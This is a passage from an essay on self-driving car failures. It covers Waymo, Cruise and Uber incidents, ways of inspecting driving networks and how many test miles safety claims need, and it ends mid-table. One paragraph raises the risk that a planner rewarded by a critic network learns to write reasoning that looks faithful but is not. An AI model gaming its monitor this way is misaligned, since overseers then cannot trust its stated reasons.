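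On the day of the event, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, describes the permanent remedy as still under development. Like the Austin district's demand to keep robotaxis off the road at school bus hours, these restrictions work whatever the cause of the failure, but somebody has to predict the flood. A rule based on the weather would miss a flood from a burst water main on a dry day.

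### Thirteen cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. The following April, its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. The roadworks were planned in advance, so information about them existed before any car arrived. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company restricted freeway driving until it had put in place "operational mitigations", which included better awareness of closures and a better response to them.

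On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones that closed them. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It did not name those hazards, but a car might have swerved into an empty-looking lane to avoid debris or a slow truck, for example.

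The mitigations after Phoenix evidently did not prevent this, perhaps because they were aimed too narrowly at what had just happened. Better information about planned ramp closures helps a car that would otherwise miss a sign, but not one that detects the cones and gives something else priority. Waymo's school bus recall involved a similar conflict, between waiting for a bus and keeping out of its way.

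Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. On 16 June it began releasing new software that is meant to recognise construction zones better, give them the right priority over other hazards and slow the car when it may be in one. The company also made more remote assistance available for cars that enter these zones. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, before the last vehicles received the update on 29 June.

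### Sorting the causes

The table groups the cases by the most direct cause of the dangerous behaviour. Several cases fit more than one label, and some of the filings contain too little detail to determine which fits best.

| Case | Type of cause | What went wrong | Link to a learned component in the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Missing requirement, which led to wrong predictions | No provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk | None stated |
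| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Missed object | Collision software had the woman in the wrong place | Exponent describes the prediction model as learned, but does not say so of the collision software |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | Wrong prediction | Software misjudged where the pickup would go | None stated |
| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | Missed object, in effect | Software detected the pole but rated it nearly harmless | None stated |
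| Waymo, power cut, 2025 | Unclear, perhaps a missing requirement | Cars froze when traffic lights went dark | None stated |
| Waymo, flood, 2026 | Missing requirement or conflict between priorities | Car slowed for deep water but did not stop | None stated |
| Waymo, Phoenix freeways, 2026 | Missed object | Software did not recognise ramp closure signs | None stated |
| Waymo, Bay Area freeways, 2026 | Conflict between priorities, missed object or both | Software ranked other hazards above the closure | None stated |

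Cases marked "none stated" may still have involved a learned component. Waymo describes its perception and prediction as learned, so a network probably produced the pole's damage score and the forecast for the pickup. Uber's classifier was probably a network too. The sources name a learned model only in the Cruise case, and its forecast that the woman would clear the lane was correct. The problem was that the car acted on this forecast by speeding up towards a person in a crosswalk, when, as Koopman notes, California law requires drivers to slow down.

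### Opacity or ordinary omissions

Investigators mostly traced the Tempe crash to explicit design choices rather than to a network they couldn't interpret, which suggests that opacity was not the main reason for these failures. Engineers had chosen to have the software discard an object's history whenever it reclassified the object, assign no goal to pedestrians outside crosswalks, and delay braking for a second. Anyone reading the design in 2017 could have asked what would happen to a person who crossed mid-block while the software kept changing its classification. Much the same is true of Cruise's rule about pulling over. These were ordinary omissions, and the companies fixed them largely by changing the rules.

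The variety of situations on the road explains fewer of these failures than companies sometimes suggest. Some of the events were rare, such as a pedestrian being thrown from one car in front of another, or a pickup being towed backwards across two lanes. The crash into the pole required several conditions to coincide, each of them common, and no list could include every such combination. But roadworks, floods, power cuts and people crossing where they shouldn't are part of normal driving. Waymo could have named all of these as triggers before it put a car on the road, and very likely did. It evidently did not know that its software would handle them badly.

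Opacity probably matters here. The NTSB documented that Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of the woman, but its account does not explain why the software classified her as a vehicle, then a bicycle, then neither. Waymo has not explained why a solid wooden pole got a low damage score, or why its cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs five times in one day. Its remedy for the construction zones includes software that will "improve the recognition" of them. We would expect such vague wording if nobody could identify a faulty instruction, though a company might also use it for a fault it fully understood.

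The reports are also more likely to identify a bad rule than a failure caused by opacity. An investigator who finds a bad rule can quote it, but a neural network contains nothing comparable to quote, so the explanation ends at "did not recognise". The reports would look much the same even if opacity had contributed to every one of these cases. They give good grounds for blaming design omissions in Tempe and in the Cruise dragging, but no grounds for ruling out opacity in the other cases.

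The two explanations can also work together. Uber held back the brakes because its engineers did not trust the system's detections. When developers cannot prevent a component's errors, or tell them from its correct outputs, they add rules to limit the damage, and those rules can cause other failures. Still, Uber could have guarded against the changing classifications without understanding them. Its engineers could have found the changes in the logs, and keeping an object's history was conventional engineering.

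### What case reports leave out

Case reports cover only the failures that somebody noticed. The public knows that Cruise's car accelerated towards a woman in a crosswalk because a different driver then hit her and investigators went through the data. If she had reached the other side, the same behaviour would probably have gone unrecorded. NHTSA had some sign of a wider problem. After two reports of crashes, it opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians, and it found two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The recall Cruise then filed dealt only with what its cars did after a collision.

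A company decides how to describe its own defect, and NHTSA's form lets it reveal very little. Waymo left the field for the cause blank for the flood and the construction zones, and the entry for the towed pickup is "NR", apparently for "not reported". The entry is also "NR" in Cruise's notices about articulated vehicles and unexpected braking, and in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the official form for the dragging. Cruise explained that crash in an attached account, and Waymo briefly explained the pickup case in a public statement, so a company may know something about the cause even when the form doesn't give one. But readers who have only the form cannot tell whether the company withheld the cause or never found it.

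Outside reviews also have limits. Exponent worked from Cruise's documents, data and staff interviews, and it had too little time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Large parts of its published review are blacked out, including much of the description of how the car detects collisions. The NTSB reconstructed the Tempe crash from data that Uber supplied, but its investigators could ask for a playback of the sensor records and draw up the timeline themselves.

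Regulators may not even learn the basic facts. In a report that Cruise published, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October 2023. Cruise's representatives planned to show the full video and rely on it to convey what had happened. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

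A handful of cases also cannot show how common a type of failure is. These come from Uber, Cruise and Waymo, and most involve Waymo, partly because it has a large driverless fleet on public roads and files recall notices. Comparing its number of recalls with another company's would therefore be misleading, and sources differ even on that number. Parks counts six. Wired, as quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1547* (2026), counted the construction-zone recall as the fourth since February 2024, although Waymo had filed six notices by then. Some cases also have no explanation yet. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school, and Parks reports that NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

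## Why test scores hide failures, and what looking inside a network adds

Companies also look for faults before a car drives in public. They usually score the car's network on held-out data, meaning recordings that the engineers did not use to train it. A network that detects 99 per cent of the pedestrians in these recordings will probably detect about 99 per cent in new recordings of the same kind. But the score does not show what the missed pedestrians have in common, or how well the network will do on other kinds of recordings.

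### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) identifies one reason why models with good scores go wrong in use. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. Those models may still behave differently elsewhere. A similar problem arises in algebra when there are too few equations to determine the unknowns. If the only equation is x + y = 10, then x and y could be 5 and 5, or 9 and 1. A test that checks only the sum passes both solutions, so anyone who later relies on x alone gets an arbitrary number.

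The unknowns in a neural network are its weights, and there are often millions of them. Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the random seed. Two training runs that differ only in the seed end with different weights. If both networks score 99 per cent, the engineers have no reason to prefer either one.

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same kind of model repeatedly, varying only choices, such as the random seed, that left the held-out score unchanged. Then they ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe one behaviour. For a pedestrian detector, a stress test might compare day with night, add noise to the images, or show the same person with and without a hat. They found that models with equal held-out scores got different stress-test results in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

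Models trained on the same data fail in different ways. Misleading data alone should make them all fail in much the same way, so it can't be the full explanation. This variation matters to a company that retrains its networks often, because each retraining picks a new model from the many that would score equally well. Stress-test results for the old version therefore don't carry over to the new one, even if the held-out score hasn't changed.

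None of these experiments involved driving, but driving networks are trained in the same kind of way. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every required behaviour that the held-out score does not guarantee. This is sensible, but it works only for behaviours that somebody has thought of. In Koopman's example, a car trained in summer makes mistakes when it encounters a hat, and its developers would have tested for this only if they had already thought that hats might matter.

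### Learned shortcuts

A learned shortcut is a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the training data but doesn't make it right. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, found what looks like one in a Google network that named the objects in photographs. They started with an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels, step by step, to raise the network's score for "dumbbell". The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with arms attached, presumably because most of the training photographs showed someone lifting the dumbbell.

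The pictures are evidence that an arm raised the network's score for "dumbbell". People often retell this as the stronger claim that the network could recognise a dumbbell only if an arm was holding it. Testing the network on a few photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor would settle whether that is true.

D'Amour and colleagues cite a case with more serious consequences, in which a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the ink marks that surgeons draw around lesions they consider cancerous. The held-out photographs contained the same marks, so the shortcut raised the test score. In real use, the network is meant to help a doctor who has not yet judged the lesion, so there would be no ink. More training on the same photographs would not have helped, because a network that ignored the ink would have scored worse. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, the shortcut and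 the proper solution score the same, and which one the engineers get may depend on the random seed.

### High scores without current camera images

The obvious shortcut for a driving network is to rely on the car's own motion. A car that is braking now will nearly always still be braking half a second later, so a planner can score well by continuing whatever the car is already doing. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes models that "drive by inertia" and fail badly when the car needs to do something different.

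The test on nuScenes, an older set of recorded drives, compared a planned path with the one the human driver took. Researchers found that simple networks got competitive scores when given the car's speed and a navigation command but no images. Newer tests are meant to prevent this. NAVSIM leaves out scenes where continuing at constant speed is good enough, then simulates four seconds of the planned path and scores it on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort.

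Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, checked whether the change had worked. They took DrivoR, a leading end-to-end planner, and replaced its camera input with stored summaries of camera images from up to ten earlier drives that passed within 20 metres of the same spot. These memories contain the road layout and perhaps some sign that the place is usually busy, but nothing about the cars, pedestrians and traffic lights in the scene under test.

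| What drove | Overall score | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 20.7 | 68.0 | 19.4 |
| DrivoR with the car's motion and route command only | 72.9 | 96.1 | 62.8 |
| DrivoR with memories instead of cameras | 91.1 | 98.3 | 86.0 |
| DrivoR with cameras | 93.7 | 99.0 | 90.0 |
| Human driver | 94.8 | 100.0 | 87.5 |

The planner had no information about the car ahead but rarely hit it. This is partly because the planner drove more cautiously, especially where traffic is usually dense, and a slow car meets few others in four seconds. It also stopped at some red lights and crosswalks. In most of those scenes, the car was already braking when the test began because the human driver in the recording had reacted, so the starting speed gave the planner some information about what to do.

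DrivoR may react perfectly well to a pedestrian when its cameras are on, but this finding shows that a NAVSIM score cannot establish that. Other tests are harder to pass from memory. On Bench2Drive, where a planner drives whole simulated routes and gets new images after every step, replacing the cameras lowered scores far more than on NAVSIM. Löwens and colleagues also tested planners in places absent from the training data, and the results did not suggest that the planners had simply memorised locations.

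Song and colleagues trained a language-based planner without any images, and it scored 92.5 out of 100 in simulated driving. A planner with images and written reasoning scored 92.4, and swapping its images for a contradictory scene barely changed its score. The researchers then gave a related planner false data about the car's motion, adding a sideways speed equal to a tenth of its forward speed, but left the images showing the car's true heading. On average, the end of the planned path moved by 5.9 metres, about twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car. GPT-4o, a much larger general model with no special training for driving, moved its path by 2.6 metres in the same test.

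These results predict where such a planner will fail. When a car is cruising at a steady speed, nothing in its motion data suggests braking, so the planner may not brake if, for example, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. This rarely happens, so a planner with this fault can still get an excellent average score.

### Maps of the pixels that mattered

One way to catch a shortcut is to check which parts of an image a decision depended on. A saliency map colours each pixel by its importance to the network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the score for "pedestrian" would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. If the score were 3 times pixel A plus 0.1 times pixel B, the map would show A as thirty times as important as B. Real networks are more complicated, but software can compute the gradient for every pixel at once. Colour over the person's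 body is reassuring, but if it lies on the stripes of the crosswalk instead, the network may have learned to predict pedestrians from stripes.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a simple check on saliency maps. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a map that explains the network should change when the weights do. The researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and drew the maps again. Plain gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, which marks broader regions. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed, and still traced the outline of a bird when the network could no longer recognise anything.

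Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines the objects in an image without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues also trained new networks on images whose labels had been shuffled. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels and did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, much as one would expect with a working network. An engineer who saw a pedestrian outlined in such a map could wrongly conclude that the network had learned what pedestrians look like.

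*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend on the images and the task. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the network's weights are. The paper therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain and guided backpropagation passed. This is a fair defence of the methods, but passing shows only that a map responds to what the network learned, not that the map is correct, because nobody has a correct map to compare it with. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to networks that locate objects as well as name them, which is closer to what a car needs.

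Maps that highlight parts of an image have further limits in driving. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) point out in *Driving the Wrong Way* that a network may respond to lighting or weather, which have no particular place in the image to highlight. In one planner they studied, the design of the image-processing layers tended to produce high values in the centre of the image, which could hide the real signal.

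A saliency map also needs an image to start from. After a crash, engineers can map the frames in which the network failed to detect a person. Before a crash, they would have to search maps of ordinary scenes that the network handled correctly for signs that it relied on the wrong features. This could catch a problem like the ink marks, but only if a person notices something odd in one of a great many pictures. Some run-time monitors do this checking automatically, using related maps of a network's attention.

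### Counting the units that a test activates

Programmers who test ordinary software track coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests have run. Tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run. *DeepXplore* (2017) applied the idea to neural networks. A network consists of many small units, called neurons, that each output a number. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output has exceeded a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

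DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and one starting image. It uses gradients to change the image so that one network's output differs from the others' and a previously inactive unit becomes active. Users can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as different lighting or an object covering part of the view. If three networks steer left and the fourth steers right, at least one of them is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the image by hand. The generated images activated 34.4 per cent more units on average than the same number of randomly picked images. Retraining on them raised accuracy by up to 3 per cent.

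DeepTest (Tian et al., 2018) applied the approach to driving networks. It searched for combinations of image transformations, such as blurring or added fog, that increased coverage, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). These transformations don't change the road's position, so the steering should stay about the same, and a large change in steering suggests a fault.

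Researchers soon began to doubt coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached close to 100 per cent coverage, and reports further faulty behaviour found after coverage was complete. The first result seems to conflict with DeepXplore's large gain over random images, though a lower threshold for counting a unit as active might explain the difference. Researchers then proposed finer measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines one of them, which divides the range of values that each unit produced in training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach.

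Even the finer coverage measures may not show how well a network has been tested. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that coverage has only a limited correlation with robustness, a network's ability to keep its answer when the input changes slightly. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) likewise argues that high coverage does not show that a testing method is effective.

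The analogy with program lines is probably the problem. A line of code does a particular job, and a mistake in it shows up when it runs, whereas a network's wrong answer usually comes from many units together. A unit that responds to vertical edges will respond to a lamp post, so a test set with no pedestrians can still count as fully covering that unit. DeepXplore did find real errors, but its search for disagreement between networks may have contributed more than coverage did. That search can also miss errors, because networks that all learned the same shortcut from the same data will give the same wrong answer.

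### Proof for every input in a region

A test checks one input at a time, while a formal proof covers every input in a defined region, including inputs nobody would think of trying.

Suppose a toy network has two inputs, the gap to the car ahead in metres and the closing speed in metres per second. Unit A computes the speed minus half the gap, and unit B computes the gap minus the speed. Like the units in many real networks, each outputs zero if its result would be negative. The braking strength is A minus three times B. An engineer wants to prove that the network always brakes when the gap is between 4 and 8 metres and the closing speed is between 8 and 10 metres per second.

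Within those limits, A is smallest, at 4, when the speed and the gap are both 8. B is largest at the same point, where it is 0. The braking strength is therefore never below 4. These two short calculations cover all of the infinitely many combinations of gap and speed in the region.

This proof was easy because B stayed at zero throughout. When a unit may be active or inactive within the region, an exact proof has to cover both cases. Twenty such units give about a million combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10^90. Proof software can rule out many combinations without checking each one, but the work still tends to grow steeply with the number of units, and networks that process camera images have far more than 300. A faster method tracks only the highest and lowest value that each unit could take. These ranges widen from layer to layer, and the final range for braking strength may run from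 minus 500 to plus 900, which is too wide to prove anything useful.

Even with unlimited computing power, engineers would still face the problem of defining the region of images that a proof should cover. They can define some regions exactly. For example, they might take one video frame showing a pedestrian and include every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 1 per cent in brightness. A proof for this region would guarantee that very faint noise can't make the network miss the pedestrian in that frame. It would not even cover the next frame, because once the pedestrian has moved a little, pixels along her outline switch from coat to background, and their brightness may change by far more than 1 per cent.

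Engineers need a proof that covers every image containing a pedestrian. That set has to include images of people of every height, in any pose and clothing, some of them half hidden behind vans, and exclude images that show only statues or posters of people. Defining it would take an exact rule for deciding from the pixels whether a pedestrian is present, and engineers who had that rule could use it in the car instead of the network.

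Proof is better suited to later stages of a modular system. A planner that works from a list of objects has fewer inputs, and each has a clear meaning, so engineers might be able to prove that it brakes for any pedestrian on the list who is in the car's path. But the proof's usefulness would depend on the accuracy of the list. In Tempe, Uber's software never classified the woman with the bicycle as a pedestrian, so a proof about pedestrians would not have applied to her. Some end-to-end models have no such list.

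### Concepts inside two driving models

Newer work tries to translate a network's internal numbers into concepts that people can name. Single units are little help because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Motzkus and Bernhard used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the driving model's internal values as a combination of entries from a dictionary. Only a few entries may be active at a time, which pushes each towards a single meaning. The researchers looked for that meaning in the scenes that activated an entry most strongly. Several entries, for instance, responded to a car ahead but differed in how they reacted to its distance, type and colour.

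Motzkus and Bernhard applied the method to two research planners, iPAD and GTRS. Removing iPAD's rear camera changed none of the activity they were measuring. The planner received the rear images but didn't use them, apparently because nothing in the training data rewarded it for doing so. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that other models trained on NAVSIM data have the same gap. A car with this fault might change lanes in front of a fast vehicle approaching from behind.

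GTRS rates each possible path separately for collisions, traffic lights and other matters. Its rating for traffic lights depended partly on an entry for a car close in front, probably because cars queue at red lights in the recordings. If the planner relies on the queue, it may handle red lights worst when it is the first to reach one on an empty road. This is a specific trigger that could be tested, though Motzkus and Bernhard do not report doing so. The planner scored 0.999 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights, which may mean that the light itself has enough influence on the rating, or that few test scenes check whether it does.

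They also tried to repair GTRS without retraining it, by switching off three dictionary entries that had a harmful or suspicious influence on several ratings. The overall score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, and the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972, but progress along the route fell from 0.638 to 0.538.

The gain is hard to interpret. Motzkus and Bernhard do not explain what the three entries stand for, and they report no comparison with switching off three others at random. The repaired planner also drives more cautiously, and Löwens and colleagues found that caution protects a NAVSIM score even when a planner has no working cameras. The edit may therefore have raised the score by slowing the car down rather than by removing a fault.

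The dictionary is also only an approximation of the model. Inserting the autoencoder, before any repair, lowered GTRS's score from 0.524 to 0.496, even though it reproduced more than 99 per cent of the variation in the internal values. The variation it missed evidently matters for driving. Some of it might well represent rare situations, since an autoencoder learns mostly from common ones. Some entries also lack a clear meaning, and Motzkus and Bernhard consider a complete dictionary of named concepts generally unattainable.

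### Whether written reasons determine the manoeuvre

Such translation would be unnecessary for models that write out their reasons, if those were the real reasons. Manalu and colleagues found that rewriting the reasons had a limited effect on the planned path. They also altered the scenes. They erased the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. They prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for its predecessor Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

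The new text consistently stopped mentioning the erased object, which shows that the text depends on what the cameras record and is not a stock phrase. But the planned path did not always match the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, yet it planned almost the same path.

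After announcing a move to the left, AutoVLA typically planned paths that ended about 7 metres to one side of those it planned after announcing a move to the right. For Alpamayo-1.5, the difference was 1 centimetre. Alpamayo-R1 went the way it had announced in 59 of 121 scenes, again about what would be expected by chance. The two Alpamayo models share a design, but the newer one had extra training by trial and reward. Its paths respond more consistently to changes in the text, so training can apparently strengthen the connection between the two. However, the extra training did not make the model any more reliable at going left or right as announced.

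Song and colleagues mirrored the record of a car's recent sideways movement, so that a drift to the left appeared as a drift to the right, but did not change the images. In every sample they inspected, the text followed the images and still argued for the correct direction, but the planned path followed the false motion data and went the other way.

Chembu and colleagues asked models to plan a path as if something in the scene had been different, for example as if a green light had been red. Most models either overreacted or planned the same path as for the real scene. The researchers also compared driving models with general models built on the same language component, and found that training for driving had lowered scores on questions about cause and effect by 2 to 34 percentage points. A language model drafted the scene descriptions behind these questions, and human reviewers had to correct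 46 per cent of them. Some errors may therefore remain in the answer key, but they seem unlikely to explain a difference of 34 points.

The weak link has practical causes. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* notes that writing out an argument takes too long for real-time driving, and that some designs produce the text and the path in parallel from the same visual data. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) adds that even when language improves driving scores, it is unclear whether the cause is better reasoning or new shortcuts.

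*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) attempts to fix this by training a planner on about 100,000 driving scenarios and rewarding it for an accurate path, the right format, and reasoning that a separate critic network rates as faithful. The risk is that the planner learns to write text that the critic rates highly even when it isn't faithful. Interventions like those of Manalu and colleagues would be a good way to check, because they measure how the path changes when the text or the scene does.

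For now, the text may be more useful for showing what the model detected than for explaining the car's manoeuvre. If the model's description of a street leaves out a woman standing in it, engineers have some reason to suspect that the model missed her. Even if the description mentions her and includes a plan to slow down, they still have to check that the car does so.

### Failures predicted in advance

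Saliency maps and written reasons have mostly helped to explain behaviour that somebody had already identified. Methods that change an input and measure what happens are better suited to foreseeing failures. Song and colleagues deliberately caused wrong turns before any such planner had made one on a road, although earlier results on nuScenes had already pointed to the car's own motion as a possible cause. DeepXplore depended less on such hints because it could find individual errors that nobody had predicted. A failed attempt to prove that a network meets a requirement can also reveal unforeseen errors, since it often yields a specific input that breaks the requirement, but this works only for networks small enough to analyse.

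Looking inside networks has led to at least two predictions of failures that nobody had reported. The first is that iPAD may fail because it doesn't use its rear camera, and the second is that GTRS may fail because its traffic-light rating depends on the car in front. Engineers could have found the camera problem from outside by blanking the images and comparing the planned paths. The traffic-light link would have been much harder to find that way, because they would first have had to suspect it. Nobody knows yet whether either problem causes failures, because nobody has tested iPAD with a fast car approaching from behind or GTRS at a red light with no queue.

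If they do, engineers will know a kind of failure and what triggers it, but not how often it happens. Even if they know that a planner relies on the queue, they won't know how often a car meets a red light on an empty road, or how often it would then drive through. The studies also used research models, and tested most of them on recorded or simulated scenes. A robotaxi company could run the same experiments on its own software, where a confirmed prediction would be far more useful.

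## How much test driving can prove

Test driving measures how often a car fails by counting its failures over many miles. It suits opaque systems because it requires no understanding of the software. But serious crashes are rare, so a clean record proves little unless it covers a very large number of miles.

### Three divided by the rate

Suppose a car has the same small chance r of a fatal crash in every mile, regardless of what happened in earlier miles. Its chance of driving one mile without a fatal crash is 1 − r, so its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)^n. For very small r, this is almost exactly e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718.

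Suppose the car has driven n miles without a death, and its maker wants to show that r is below some limit. If a car with r exactly at the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of such a record, statisticians say there is 95 per cent confidence that r is below the limit. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the maker needs rn to be about 3, which means driving about 3/r miles.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this to road deaths for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. In 2013 the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

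This is the easiest of the three tasks that Kalra and Paddock considered. The second is to estimate a death rate to within 20 per cent. Chance alone makes a count of x deaths vary by about the square root of x, so an estimate this precise requires about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The third is to show that a car with a death rate 20 per cent below the human one is better. That takes 5 billion miles for an even chance of success and 11 billion for an 80 per cent chance. If the car were only 5 per cent better, it would take 215 billion.

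| Miles needed, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| To show a rate no higher than this, with no such event in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate this rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20 per cent improvement, with an 80 per cent chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

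These figures depend on the assumptions that the car's failure rate stays constant and that the human rate is known exactly. Kalra and Paddock admit that the second assumption is generous, since the human death rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles. Their human rate also covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, so it is a poor benchmark for a robotaxi that drives only in cities.

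The estimates also assumed a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any at the time. At Waymo's two million miles a week, 275 million miles would take less than three years, though 11 billion would still take over a century. The smallest figure is therefore feasible, but only for a company that already carries passengers on public roads, so the evidence would come too late to inform the decision to allow that.

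Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes the need for billions of miles, arguing that RAND and others relied on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. With a different method he finds that fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China need only millions of miles, although Sweden's roads are so safe that a fleet there would need 1.9 billion. His objection holds for RAND's larger figures, but Kalra and Paddock did not use the bell curve to get 275 million. Young's method should still require about 2.3/r miles without a death, or roughly 210 million at the US rate. The two sides mostly differ over what they want to show. Young's goal is a car that kills almost nobody, and telling such a car from a human driver takes fewer miles than detecting a 20 per cent improvement.

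### An older argument about aircraft

Computer scientists had the same argument about aircraft software in the early 1990s. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a flight computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. At that rate, testing a single copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

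One approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the fall in the failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over six bugs. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

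Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why software improves more slowly as testing goes on. Some faults cause failures often and others hardly ever. Testing tends to find the frequent ones first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In one command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

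Littlewood and Strigini also derived a rule for somebody who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability. If the program has run for t hours without a failure, that person should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without one. By the same formula, a car that has driven a million miles without a failure has a 50 per cent chance of driving another million without one, but only a 9 per cent chance of driving another ten million.

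Cars have an easier target than aircraft. At 25 mph, the death rate for human drivers works out to about one death per 3.7 million hours, whereas the flight computer is allowed to fail only once in 10 billion hours. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini said their basic message still held, but complained that readers thought they had claimed a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can prove. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its makers can feasibly collect.

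### What a rate leaves out

Suppose two companies' self-driving fleets each have ten crashes in ten million miles. All of the first fleet's crashes involve a car turning across a cyclist's path, while the second fleet's have nothing in common. The crash rates are identical, but the first company might prevent most of its future crashes with one repair, and the second has little idea what will go wrong next.

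A crash rate also leaves out failures that happened not to cause a crash. Waymo's cars failed to wait for school buses, but the company reported no collisions as a result, so even a perfect count of its crashes would not have included these failures. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Koopman (2025) makes the related objection that an average may look good even if the car has shifted risk onto one group of people or drives negligently in some situations.

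Engineers can use a log that sorts failures by kind, but not a total count alone, to estimate how likely the next failure is to be of a kind nobody has seen. Under the Good-Turing estimate, that chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

In an invented log of 1,000 failures, 60 kinds appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 60/1,000, or 6 per cent. If one failure is removed from the log at random, there is a 6 per cent chance that its kind doesn't appear among the other 999, because this is true only of the 60 failures whose kind appears once. The next failure on the road should be of a new kind about as often, provided it comes from the same software driving in the same conditions.

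The same number also gives an estimate of how much repairs could reduce failures. If the engineers fixed every kind of failure in the log without adding new faults, only the unseen kinds would remain, and together they would cause failures at about 6 per cent of the old rate.

The result depends on how the engineers sort the log. They might file every violation in Austin under "passed a stopped school bus", or they might use separate categories for the cars that made way for a bus, the cars that may have misread its lights, and the one car that a remote agent wrongly released. Finer sorting produces more kinds that appear only once, which raises the estimate. The estimate also doesn't show what the unseen kinds are or how much harm they would do. Recall notices can't replace the log, because one notice may cover dozens of events. Only the company, or a regulator with access to its records,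 could do the calculation properly.

### When most failures are one of a kind

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagined two cars that differ only in how many kinds of unsafe surprise they can meet. The first can be surprised in 100 ways and the second in 100,000. Each car meets a surprise once in a million miles, so each meets about 1,000 in a billion miles of testing. The rows on kinds seen are calculated from his figures.

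| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
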